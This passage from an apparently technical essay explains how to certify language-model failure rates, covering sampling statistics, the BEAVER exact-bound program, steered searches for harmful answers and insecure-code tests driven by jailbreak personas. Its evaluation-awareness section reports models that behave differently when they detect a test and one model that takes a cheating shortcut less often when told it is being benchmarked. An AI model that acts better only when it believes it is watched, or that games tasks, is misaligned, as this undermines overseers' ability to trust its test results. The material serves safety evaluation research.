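Here m is the number of prompts per seed and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same seed. A correlation of only 0.1 reduces the 1,000 prompts to the equivalent of about 170 independent ones and raises the bound to about 1.8%. This correction is approximate and does not prove the bound. To get a valid interval, the tester can draw a new seed for every trial. Sampling ten answers to each prompt creates the same problem, with the prompt in the role of the seed.

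A tester can also keep the seeds fixed and make them part of the specification, as Wang and colleagues in effect do. Their pool of 100 questions for each harmful request comes from 20 "actors", people or books connected with the request, such as Alfred Nobel for one about explosives. Given this pool, their sequences are independent and the interval is valid. The interval covers nine billion sequences, but these all come from the same 20 actors, so an attack based on any other actor is outside the distribution.

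Wang and colleagues varied the size of the pool for one request from 50 to 150 questions, and the bounds changed only modestly. They also repeated one certification ten times and got similar bounds each time. Repeating it with the same pool measures only how much the bounds vary with the sequences sampled. Building a new pool from new actors each time would show how much the choice of actors matters.

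### Many intervals at once

A 95% interval may miss the true rate 5% of the time, so researchers who publish many intervals should expect some to be wrong. Wang and colleagues computed 1,632 intervals, covering six models and 68 harmful requests with four distributions each, and they mention no correction for this. Up to about 82 of those intervals could be wrong by chance alone.

This problem barely affects their main results, which are medians over dozens of intervals, because a few errors hardly move a median. The smaller counts in their comparison with fixed tests are less reliable. For each model, they counted the specifications whose certified lower bound was more than five percentage points above the rate of catastrophic answers in a fixed set of conversations. On chemical and biological requests, the count was 29 of 112 for DeepSeek-R1, but only one for Claude Sonnet 4, one for gpt-oss-120b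 and three for Nova Premier. A lower bound exceeds the true rate up to 2.5% of the time, so chance alone could produce about three such cases in 112. Only the count for DeepSeek-R1 and similar counts for Mistral and Llama are good evidence that fixed conversations understate the risk.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one of m intervals is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances, so a tester who wants 95% confidence in all of them together allows each one a 5%/m chance of being wrong. For 1,632 intervals with 50 samples each, a run with no failures would then give an upper bound of 19.9% on the failure rate instead of 7.1%. More samples can offset this, and the number needed for a given bound grows only with the logarithm of m. Certifying 1,632 failure rates below 1 in 1,000 takes about 10,400 samples each, all without failures, which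 is 3.5 times as many as for a single rate.

The correction matters most when a developer picks the best of several results. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate models, each with a true failure rate just above 7.1%. Each model has a 2.5% chance of getting through 50 samples without a failure, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975^20, or 40%. If the developer releases that model with its uncorrected interval, the certificate is false. The developer can avoid this by choosing the model on one set of samples and certifying it on another.

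### New weights and other settings

Developers update models often, and a new version is not always safer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's report on these two models, in which the company describes "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and a change it made to the models' refusal boundaries in response. A certificate for the previous version would not have revealed these regressions.

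A small change to the weights can do more harm to a certificate than a small change in the prompts, because differences between the old and new models accumulate over an answer. Suppose the two models' probabilities for the next token are never more than 0.1% apart in total variation. Then one can sample from both so that they pick the same token at least 99.9% of the time at each step. Over 500 tokens, this guarantees identical answers only 0.999^500, or about 61%, of the time, so the failure rate could have changed by as much as 39 percentage points. The actual change is probably smaller, but the only way to prove that is to test again.

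If the developer used failures from the old test to improve the model, the new test needs new prompts. A model trained on the old prompts may pass them and still fail on similar ones, and the count would no longer come from random draws.

The same calculation applies to a change of temperature. In Nazeri and colleagues' example, harmful answers turned up at temperature 1.0 but not at 0.7, so a clean certificate at one setting can fail to hold at another. Temperature also affects how failures are spread over the prompts. Under greedy decoding, a failure rate of 2% means that 2% of the prompts always fail, whereas at temperature 1 the same rate may come from many more prompts that fail occasionally.

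### Models that recognise a test

Even when a tester uses the right weights, settings and kind of prompt, the results can be misleading because the model detects the test and behaves differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A language model can use only its training and its input text, so it can distinguish tests from real use only if the two differ in some way. Evaluation awareness is therefore a case of distribution shift, and the shift may be a detail the tester never considered, such as an unusually tidy file name.

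In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the interaction came from an evaluation, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated each model's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. The models reached between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

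These figures give a lower bound on the total variation distance. If the distance between two distributions is δ, no method of distinguishing them can have an AUROC above 1 − (1 − δ)²/2. An AUROC of 0.76 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.31, and 0.89 implies at least 0.53. If the failure rate in tests is 1%, the inequality for a change of distribution can't rule out a rate in real use of over 30% at the first distance, or over 50% at the second.

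That is only what is mathematically possible, and a careful specification may resemble real use more closely than the public benchmarks in this study do. Some of the difference was also unrelated to testing. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in scores for real transcripts depended on which model wrote the answers. They regard their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, if it answers the questions honestly.

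A certificate's reliability in real use depends on how much the failure rate changes outside the test. OpenAI's researchers tested whether coding agents built on six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in anonymised logs of Codex, the company's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test. Their written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, against 5% to 24% in real use. A Clopper-Pearson interval from 50 samples is never more than about 29 points wide, so a difference of 37 points could put the real rate well outside it.

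The explanation seems to be what the models thought was being tested. They respected the warning 61% of the time when their reasoning identified the test's actual aim, but only 23% of the time when they concluded that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the text. Presumably they took the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers caution that the test cases only roughly match the real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore still useful for ranking models, but a certificate is a claim about the rate itself.

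In this study, the models failed less often in real use than in testing, so an upper bound on the failure rate would still have held. A lower bound could have been false, which is a problem because most published certificates show that a model is unsafe.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a programming task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line at the start of the prompt that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a clean certificate for Fable 5.2 based on prompts that look like a benchmark would be of little value, and testing Fable 5.1 would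 not have revealed the problem.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also suppress its representation of being tested. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suspicion that a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal, so the result does not necessarily mean that it behaves better for testers than for real users.

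Some studies find hardly any effect. In experiments by Knecht and colleagues, summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or deleting remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models changed their answers little or not at all. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so these experiments can't settle whether recognising a test changes its answers. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied how the framing of harmful requests affected 37 open-weight models. Of 140 effects, 21 were statistically significant, with compliance up by as much as 30 points. About seven would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the effects are probably real, but most framings made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that a model's skill at detecting tests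 does not predict how its behaviour will change, which rules out correcting a certificate with a score like the one in *EvalDetectBench*.

Developers could publish how much awareness of being tested changes a model's results, but so far this is rare. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal states suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The report gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. I think cheema is right that this makes the audit's other results hard to interpret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that an outside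 evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

A tester might discard the answers that mention a test. Suppose 42 of 50 clean samples do so, about the highest share OpenAI found. The remaining eight give an upper bound on the failure rate of 37% instead of 7.1%. Even this bound is doubtful, because the model may have detected a test in some of the eight without mentioning it, and because prompts that don't look like tests may also be the least likely to provoke a failure.

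More realistic tests would help, though OpenAI warns that newer models can recognize test settings that fooled older ones. Even a test built from real conversations can be recognizable if the tester simulates the replies from software tools and those replies are inconsistent. The surest way to remove the difference between testing and use is to check a random sample of the model's real conversations. The Clopper-Pearson interval then applies to the actual failure rate over that period, whether or not the model treats any of those conversations as tests. But a developer can do this only after release, when failures can already harm users, and it requires checking their private conversations. The failure rate may also change the next month if users ask for different things.

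## Exact bounds on the answers to one prompt

Exact bounds on a model's answers to one prompt use the token probabilities that sampling discards. A tester who samples answers keeps one token from each forward pass and ignores the probabilities of all the others. BEAVER, a program by Wadhwa and colleagues, computes both upper and lower bounds.

### The tree of possible answers

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty answer. Each branch adds one token and has the probability that the model gives that token after the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance that the model's answer starts with that text. A path that ends with the end marker is a complete answer. The probabilities of a partial answer's continuations add up to its own probability, so the probabilities of the outermost nodes, or leaves, always add up to 1, however much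 of the tree a program has built.

BEAVER begins with the root alone, as an unresolved leaf, and repeats three steps.

1. It picks the most probable unresolved leaf.
2. If the leaf is a partial answer, BEAVER expands it, which means running one forward pass and adding every continuation as a new unresolved leaf. If the leaf is a complete answer, the checker labels it good or bad, which takes no forward pass.
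3. It reads the bounds off the tree. The lower bound on the probability of a good answer is the total probability of the leaves confirmed as good. The upper bound adds the unresolved leaves, since all of them might still lead to good answers.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for Dana's email address, and the rule is that no answer may contain it. Each token in this example is a whole word, which keeps the tree small.

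| Step | Most probable unresolved leaf | Probability | Action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty answer | 1.00 | Expand: "Sorry" 0.60, "I" 0.16, the address 0.14, other words 0.10 in all | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "Sorry" | 0.60 | Expand: end 0.36, "no" 0.20, other words 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "Sorry", end | 0.36 | Check: good | 0.36 | 1 |
| 4 | "Sorry no" | 0.20 | Expand: end 0.18, other words 0.02 | 0.36 | 1 |
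| 5 | "Sorry no", end | 0.18 | Check: good | 0.54 | 1 |
| 6 | "I" | 0.16 | Expand: many words, none above 0.06 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 7 | The address | 0.14 | Expand: end 0.12, other words 0.02 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 8 | The address, end | 0.12 | Check: bad | 0.54 | 0.88 |

After five forward passes, the program has confirmed 0.54 of the probability as good and 0.12 as bad, leaving 0.34 unresolved. The probability of a good answer is between 0.54 and 0.88. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if this probability is below 0.9, so this prompt is risky even if every unresolved answer turns out to be good. A prompt is certified as safe once its lower bound reaches 0.9, and it stays undecided while 0.9 lies between the bounds.

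Under some rules, the checker can reject a branch before its answers are complete. Once an answer contains Dana's address, no later word can remove it, so the checker could have rejected the whole branch, which has probability 0.14, as soon as the address appeared. That would have saved a forward pass and lowered the upper bound to 0.86.

A real vocabulary may have 150,000 tokens, too many to store for every partial answer. BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable continuations and adds the probability of the others to the upper bound, which makes the bounds slightly wider but keeps them sound.

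### Why the most probable leaf comes first

BEAVER stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance or its budget of forward passes runs out. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no program that builds the tree one expansion at a time can reach a given tolerance in fewer forward passes.

The proof relies on the fact that an answer is never more probable than its own beginning. If a program hasn't expanded a partial answer whose probability is above the tolerance, then either that partial answer or one of its beginnings is an unresolved leaf with a probability above the tolerance. The program therefore has to expand every such partial answer to reach the tolerance. BEAVER expands exactly these, because it takes leaves in order of probability and stops at the tolerance. In the example, five partial answers have a probability above 0.1, so any program needs at least five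 forward passes to reach a tolerance of 0.1.

The theorem does not guarantee the tightest bounds for a given number of forward passes. Expanding "I" in step 6 changed neither bound, and a program that skipped it would have shown that the prompt is risky after four forward passes instead of five. Wadhwa and colleagues tried two other orders on prompts that provoke toxic language. Picking leaves at random in proportion to their probability took 2.2 to 2.4 times as many forward passes to reach the tolerance, and favouring branches where bad answers had already appeared took 1.3 to 1.7 times as many. Neither order changed the number of prompts judged risky by more than two out of 300.

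A small tolerance doesn't guarantee a small gap between the bounds, because it limits the probability of each unresolved leaf and not their total. With the model Qwen3-4B and a tolerance of 0.01, BEAVER needed 82 forward passes per toxicity prompt on average and left a gap of 27 percentage points. A tolerance of 0.0001 took about 4,070 forward passes and still left a gap of 18 points. Much of the probability is spread over a very large number of answers that are each improbable.

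### Toxic text and leaked addresses

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 300 prompts per task. The tasks included writing secure code. Each prompt combines a request with a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. As in the bias certificates, a program adds random instructions to a jailbreak. In these tests, the jailbreak gives the model a persona.

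In the toxicity task, the model has at most 32 tokens to finish a sentence chosen because it tends to provoke toxic text. An answer fails if Detoxify, a trained classifier, gives it a toxicity score of at least 0.5 at any point. BEAVER ran with a tolerance of 0.001 and at most 2,500 forward passes per prompt.

| Model | Average bounds on the chance of a toxic answer | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Undecided with sampling |
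|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9–32% | 54 | 142 | 104 | 158 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68–97% | 281 | 1 | 18 | 248 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61–100% | 262 | 0 | 38 | 268 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21–43% | 93 | 74 | 133 | 232 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76–98% | 279 | 1 | 20 | 266 |

The last column comes from a program that samples complete answers, checks each new one and adds its known probability to the good or bad total. Its bounds are also exact, but repeated answers don't tighten them, and every sampled answer needs a new forward pass for each token. With the same budget, BEAVER certified that 7.6 times as many prompts were risky and used less than a quarter of the forward passes.

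Taking the most probable leaf first explains little of BEAVER's advantage over the sampling program. For Gemma-3-12B, the standard version of BEAVER found 281 risky prompts, a version that picks leaves at random found 283, and the sampling program found 52. Both versions of BEAVER keep a tree, which lets them classify every answer that continues from a toxic word as toxic at once. The sampling program adds up the probabilities of whole answers, each of which is tiny, and by the end of its runs on Gemma-3-12B it had accounted for less than 7% of the total probability on average.

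An ordinary statistical certificate would have been a stronger baseline. Sampling 16 answers of 32 tokens takes 512 forward passes, slightly fewer than BEAVER's average of 538. If eight of the 16 are toxic, the Clopper-Pearson interval puts the failure rate above 24% at 95% confidence, so the prompt is clearly risky. Sampling 29 answers takes at most 928 forward passes and, if all are clean, would certify a failure rate below 10%. This might settle many of the 237 prompts that BEAVER left undecided for the two Qwen3 models. BEAVER's verdicts, however, need no confidence level, so a tester can check 1,500 model-prompt pairs without correcting for multiple comparisons.

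The privacy task uses emails from Enron, an energy company whose internal messages became public after it collapsed. The prompt lists five people with their addresses, gives a sixth name and asks for that person's address. The answer can be up to 16 tokens long and fails if it contains any of 3,294 Enron addresses. BEAVER certified 145 to 162 of the 300 prompts as risky, depending on the model, and the sampling program's counts differed by at most one. With so few plausible answers, both programs could find those that account for nearly all the probability, but BEAVER needed 15 to 26 forward passes per prompt, while the sampling program needed 236 to 264.

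For Qwen3-4B, the privacy failures are concentrated in about half of the prompts. BEAVER classified 153 prompts as risky and the other 147 as safe, and the average chance of a listed address across all prompts was at least 48%. Each safe prompt has at most a 10% chance of producing one, so the risky prompts must do so at least 85% of the time on average. Small differences in the request or the system prompt therefore determine whether this model nearly always complies or seldom does. The results are less informative about what the model has memorized, because the checker counts any address on the list as a leak, even if it belongs to the wrong person, and a model may work out some addresses from the pattern in the five examples.

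The 300 toxicity prompts took about 21 minutes per model on one graphics processor (two for the largest model), mostly because BEAVER ran the classifier on every node of the tree. The privacy prompts took about two minutes. Two runs with the same settings gave different verdicts on three to six prompts out of 300, because the software that runs the models returns slightly different probabilities each time. The bounds are therefore exact only up to this numerical error.

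### From single prompts to a distribution

To certify a whole prompt distribution, a tester can draw prompts at random, run BEAVER on each and count those on which the model fails more than 10% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval then bounds the share of such prompts in the distribution, not just the average failure rate. BEAVER's verdict on each prompt is exact, so the confidence level accounts only for the random choice of prompts.

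With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy distribution are risky for each of the five models. The introduction to the BEAVER paper claims this figure for all the tasks, but in its own results the lower bound for toxicity ranges from 13.8% for Qwen3-4B to 90.3% for Gemma-3-12B. The 10,000 privacy prompts come from only 50 requests and a single persona, so the privacy figure doesn't show how the models respond to other jailbreaks.

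Only the lower end of the interval bounds the true share of risky prompts, because BEAVER counts undecided prompts as not risky. For Qwen3-4B's toxicity prompts, the interval runs from 13.8% to 22.8%, but some of the 104 undecided prompts could also be risky. A tester can get a valid upper bound by counting the prompts that BEAVER certified as safe. There were 142, which puts the safe share at 41.6% or more, so up to about 58% of the distribution might be risky.

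### Steering the search towards harm

Searching answers in order of probability is a slow way to find a rare harmful one. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in ten million answers, BEAVER will reach its tolerance long before it finds them. Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internals to guide the search towards harmful answers.

As a model reads text, each of its layers turns the text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nazeri and colleagues take 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, which they get from a model without safety training, and compute the average vector for each group. The difference between the averages is a direction that should correspond to harmfulness. They then give each partial answer y a score:

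score(y) = (b / length of y + Σ cos(v, r_l(y))) × Pr(y | x)

Here r_l(y) is the model's vector for y at layer l, v is the harmful direction, and the sum runs over the layers. The cosine is close to 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The constant b raises the scores of short answers so that the search doesn't abandon a branch that looks harmless at first. The program expands the answer with the highest score and considers its 10 or 20 most probable continuations. When the checker flags one as harmful, the program adds its probability to the total and stops expanding that branch. The program uses half its budget for this search and the other half to extend the most promising answers with their most likely tokens.

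Like any sum over harmful answers, the total is a sound lower bound on the chance of harm, provided that a harmful answer stays harmful however it continues. The direction v only affects where the program searches, so if v is unrelated to harm, the bound will be low but still sound.

Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and checked the answers against a short list of chemicals. At temperature 1 and with a budget of 1,000 tokens, random sampling found no harmful answer, so the Clopper-Pearson interval began at zero. With the steered search, they proved a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on the probability of a harmful answer. The model can therefore give such an answer, but the true rate could be far higher than the bound.

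Two other experiments, with questions about robbing banks and hacking Wi-Fi, show how loose the bound can be. Random sampling from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1 found harmful answers 2.5% to 10% of the time, but the steered search's lower bounds were all below 1 in 100 million. The Clopper-Pearson lower bounds from the same number of tokens were more than 75,000 times higher, although they hold only with 95% confidence. When harm is spread over many long answers, the few that a search finds make up almost none of the total probability of harm. The harmful answers may be more useful than the bound, since a developer can train the model not to give them. In one case the search found that the model gave harmful answers after an unlikely opening token, "IAA".

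Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 toxicity prompts for each of two models. The steered search certified 6 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B and 20 for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. The steered search can't certify any prompt as safe because it gives only a lower bound on harm, whereas BEAVER certified 22 prompts as safe for Qwen3-4B. However, the test used a 10% threshold, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer harm.

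### Long answers and low failure rates

The compute needed for an exact search depends on how many partial answers are more probable than the tolerance, and that number usually grows with the length limit. Longer answers also become too improbable to check. If a model's most likely token always has a probability of 90%, its most likely answer has a probability of 3.4% after 32 tokens but falls below 0.1% after 66. With a tolerance of 0.1%, BEAVER would never check a complete answer longer than that. It could still confirm bad answers that break the rule early, but its lower bound on the probability of good answers would include only short ones.

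This makes safe prompts harder to certify than risky ones. A single toxic word can determine the outcome for a large branch of possible answers, but a refusal can take thousands of forms, and Wadhwa and colleagues observe that many of these individually fall below the tolerance.

They avoid most of the computation by limiting answers to 16 or 32 tokens and treating any answer that reaches the limit as complete. This is a serious restriction for conversation. With a limit of 128 tokens, Nazeri and colleagues found a harmful answer that gives more than 40 words of warnings about bank robbery before describing the methods. A search limited to 32 tokens would have counted the opening warnings as a good answer.

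Proving very low failure rates with BEAVER is impractical for a different reason. To prove that a model fails on a prompt less than once in 1,000 answers, BEAVER would have to leave less than 0.1% of the probability unresolved. On Qwen3-4B's toxicity prompts, each tenfold cut in the tolerance multiplied the forward passes by about seven and narrowed the gap between the bounds by four or five percentage points. If that pattern continued, closing the remaining gap of 18 points would take about ten million forward passes per prompt. Sampling 2,995 answers of 32 tokens takes about 96,000 forward passes and, if none of the answers fails, shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

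BEAVER's published bounds are for temperature 1, though it can also verify other settings. Lower temperatures are easier to verify because they concentrate probability on fewer answers. For Qwen3-4B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced the number of undecided toxicity prompts from 104 to 53 and the number of risky ones from 52 to 44. Greedy decoding produces only one answer to check, so no prompts remained undecided; 31 were risky.

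Because exact bounds require token probabilities, usually only the developer can compute them for a closed model.

### Estimating rare failures without a guarantee

Other researchers give up the guarantee in order to estimate failure rates that neither exact search nor plain sampling can reach. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out that when people query a model billions of times a day, even very rare failures will occur. They estimate the chance of a harmful answer to one prompt by importance sampling. They create an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal vectors as it runs, sample answers from the copy, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it:

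p = average over samples from the copy of [ bad(y) × P(y) / Q(y) ]

P is the probability of answer y under the original model, Q is its probability under the copy, and bad(y) is 1 if y is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original gives one harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives it once in five. Each time the answer appears in samples from the copy, it counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure. The long-run average is 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001, which matches the original's rate, and a few dozen samples are enough for a rough estimate.

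The estimate is correct on average if the copy can give every harmful answer that the original can. But if the copy almost never gives some kinds of harmful answer, the samples will usually miss them, and the estimate will be too low with no sign of the error in the samples. The Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't help, because it applies to a count of failures and not to weighted answers. A cautious tester could also add up the original model's probabilities for the distinct harmful answers in the sample. That total is an exact lower bound like that of Nazeri and colleagues, but it leaves out every harmful answer that the sample missed, which importance sampling is meant to account for.

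Failures can also be rare because few prompts cause them. The forum post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* distinguishes this from rarity among a model's answers in one situation, and describes methods for the two problems as complementary. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study rarity among prompts. For each query in a test, they measure the probability that it draws out a given behaviour. They then extend a curve beyond the data to predict how many queries after release will have a probability above some threshold, even when none in the test did. When they assumed a log-normal distribution, moderate errors about the most extreme queries led to severe underestimates of how often the behaviour would occur. A method based on the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as floods, did much better. The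 forecast is not a bound, because nobody can check from the test alone that the real queries follow the chosen curve.

Some researchers want to estimate the risk without seeing any failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that such methods could detect a broader range of catastrophic behaviour than methods that have to find an input on which the model behaves badly. An exact lower bound can't be computed without seeing failures, because it is a sum over bad answers that the program has found.

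Wu and Hilton (2024) made this aim concrete by drawing each token of a small model's input at random and estimating how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study the same problem for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and find faults in the earlier methods. Importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that produces the token, so it estimates the probability as zero. Another method splits the model's internal vectors into two parts and recombines them into a much larger set of artificial vectors. It tends to overestimate rare events because it wrongly assumes that the parts are independent.

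Parulekar and Liu instead break the rare event into a series of less rare ones. A one-in-a-million event, for example, could be split into six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. Their program starts with a population of internal vectors and scores each by how close it is to producing the target token. It discards the low scorers, replaces them with altered copies of the rest, and repeats this with a higher cut-off. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round. This method was more accurate than the recombination method on models with one and four layers, and about as accurate on one with two. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method could do better, because its errors are mostly overestimates.

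The new method relies on a fitted description of what the model's internal vectors normally look like, and any mismatch between that description and the actual vectors biases the estimate. Parulekar and Liu could measure the errors because they knew the true probabilities for their small models. Finding the true probability of a very rare failure in a large model is infeasible by plain sampling, so a developer would have no direct way to tell whether the estimate was ten times too low.

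## Certifying how securely a model writes code

Wadhwa and colleagues also used BEAVER, their program for computing exact bounds, to measure how often models write insecure code. Code suits this kind of search because one short line can make a program insecure, and a simple rule can often detect that line.

Suppose a C program stores a user's name in a buffer, a 16-byte block of memory, and a model completes the next line as `strcpy(name, input);`. The function `strcpy` copies the input until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end, even if the buffer is already full. A 200-character input therefore overwrites the memory next to the buffer, and an attacker who chooses the characters carefully may be able to take control of the program. The line `snprintf(name, sizeof name, "%s", input);` stops when the buffer is full. Both lines work for short names, so a programmer who tests only those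 will see no difference.

Security researchers classify such flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each entry, or CWE, is a numbered class of software weakness. The unchecked copy is CWE-120. Using predictable random numbers where an attacker must not be able to guess them is CWE-338, and writing a password into the program's own code is CWE-798.

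### Why no checker is always right

A program's security depends on what it does when it runs, and Wadhwa and colleagues note that it is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every program. Adding an unchecked memory copy to the end of a program that only does arithmetic makes it insecure only if the arithmetic finishes, since otherwise the program never reaches the copy. A perfect security checker could therefore determine whether any such program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

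Researchers instead choose a question that a checker can always settle, such as whether the code calls `strcpy`, and the certificate bounds how often the answer is yes. That answer doesn't always match whether the code is secure. A call to `strcpy` is harmless if an earlier line has already rejected input too long for the buffer, and a search for `strcpy` misses a loop that copies characters without a limit, which is just as dangerous.

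### BEAVER's secure-code test

Wadhwa and colleagues took their code from CyberSecEval, a benchmark introduced in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023). Each of its 486 autocomplete cases in C and C++ comes from an open-source file and stops just before a line that the benchmark labels insecure. The researchers paired each of 32 snippets with 128 adversarial system prompts, which a program generated from nine personas and 32 extra instructions. They then sampled 300 of the 4,096 pairs at random. A model could add at most 32 tokens to the code, which is usually enough because the insecure line would come first.

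The checker is CyberSecEval's detector. For C and C++, it has 26 regular expressions, which match text, and 38 queries, which match the structure of the code. An answer fails if any rule matches the completion combined with the code before it. BEAVER rejects a whole branch as soon as a rule matches, and Wadhwa and colleagues assume that no later code could undo the match. This assumption is safe for a rule that bans a function call, but it would fail for a rule that flags a missing check, because a later line might add the check.

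As in the toxicity test, a prompt is risky if the model fails on it more than 10% of the time.

| Model | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Risky according to sampling | 95% interval for the share certified as risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 85 | 29–40% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 95 | 33–45% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 80 | 34–46% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 95 | 27–38% |
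| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 130 | 46–57% |

With 95% confidence, at least 27% of the prompts in the distribution are risky for each model, and for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, at least 46% are risky. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts on toxicity but does little better than Gemma-3-12B on secure coding, so a certificate for one task is a poor predictor of how a model will do on another.

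BEAVER found 1.2 times as many risky prompts as the program that samples whole answers, with about two-thirds as many forward passes. The gain is much smaller than on toxicity, probably because a line of C has only a few likely forms, and sampling finds them quickly.

Nearly half of the 1,500 pairs of model and prompt stayed undecided. For Qwen3-4B at least, most of the undecided prompts are probably safe. When Wadhwa and colleagues cut the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001, BEAVER settled 77 more of this model's prompts, 69 of them as safe, but took 28 times as many forward passes. Narrower sampling settled even more. At temperature 0.7, with each step limited to the 20 most likely tokens and to those that make up the top 80% of the probability, 102 prompts were risky, 189 were safe and 9 were undecided. With greedy decoding, 85 were still risky. About a third of the prompts are therefore risky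 for this model under almost any setting.

These shares describe models under pressure to write bad code. According to the system prompt in the example that Wadhwa and colleagues print, the model produces test inputs for a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by feeding software unusual inputs. The prompt also states that the code will never ship and that "sanitized code is a wasted seed". A model that responds with an unchecked copy has arguably done what a legitimate user asked for. The certificate shows that such instructions often work, but not how often the same models write insecure code for a programmer who doesn't mention security.

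The range of code is also narrow. The 32 snippets have equal shares of the distribution, so Llama's 46% must involve at least 15 of them, but the guarantee does not extend to CyberSecEval's other 454 cases. The original files are public, so a model might also fail simply by reciting a line from its training data.

### Acceptable drafts, risky answers

A reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning before its answer, and people sometimes judge the model's safety by reading the chain. Wadhwa and colleagues tested how well this works with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. They sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task. They then held each chain fixed and used BEAVER to bound the probability that the answer after it would break the rule.

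On toxicity, the chains were a fairly good guide. When a chain contained a decision to refuse, BEAVER certified the answer as risky in only 6 of 103 cases for the DeepSeek model and 9 of 301 for the Qwen model. But it could rarely certify the answer as safe, because a refusal can be worded in so many ways.

For code, the researchers counted a chain as safe if the checker accepted its last code block. By this test, 49 of the DeepSeek model's 500 chains and 164 of the Qwen model's were safe. BEAVER still certified the answer as risky after 11 of the 49 (22%) and 80 of the 164 (49%).

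In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft passed because it stopped before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure. The answer included that line. The result shows that a chain can fail to reveal a risk, but it is not evidence that the models planned secure code and then wrote something else.

Risky answers were still less common after an acceptable draft. After the other chains, the answer was risky 49% of the time for the DeepSeek model and 85% of the time for the Qwen model. All these percentages are rough because there were only ten prompts, and the 80 risky answers could come from as few as two of them. For the DeepSeek model, the answers to nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others.

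### What it means that no rule matched

A "safe" verdict in these tests means that, at least 90% of the time, no rule matches the model's answer. Its value depends on how much insecure code the rules miss. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* compares the detector's verdicts with hand labels for 50 completions in each programming language. The detector flagged 79% of the insecure completions, and 96% of the completions it flagged were insecure.

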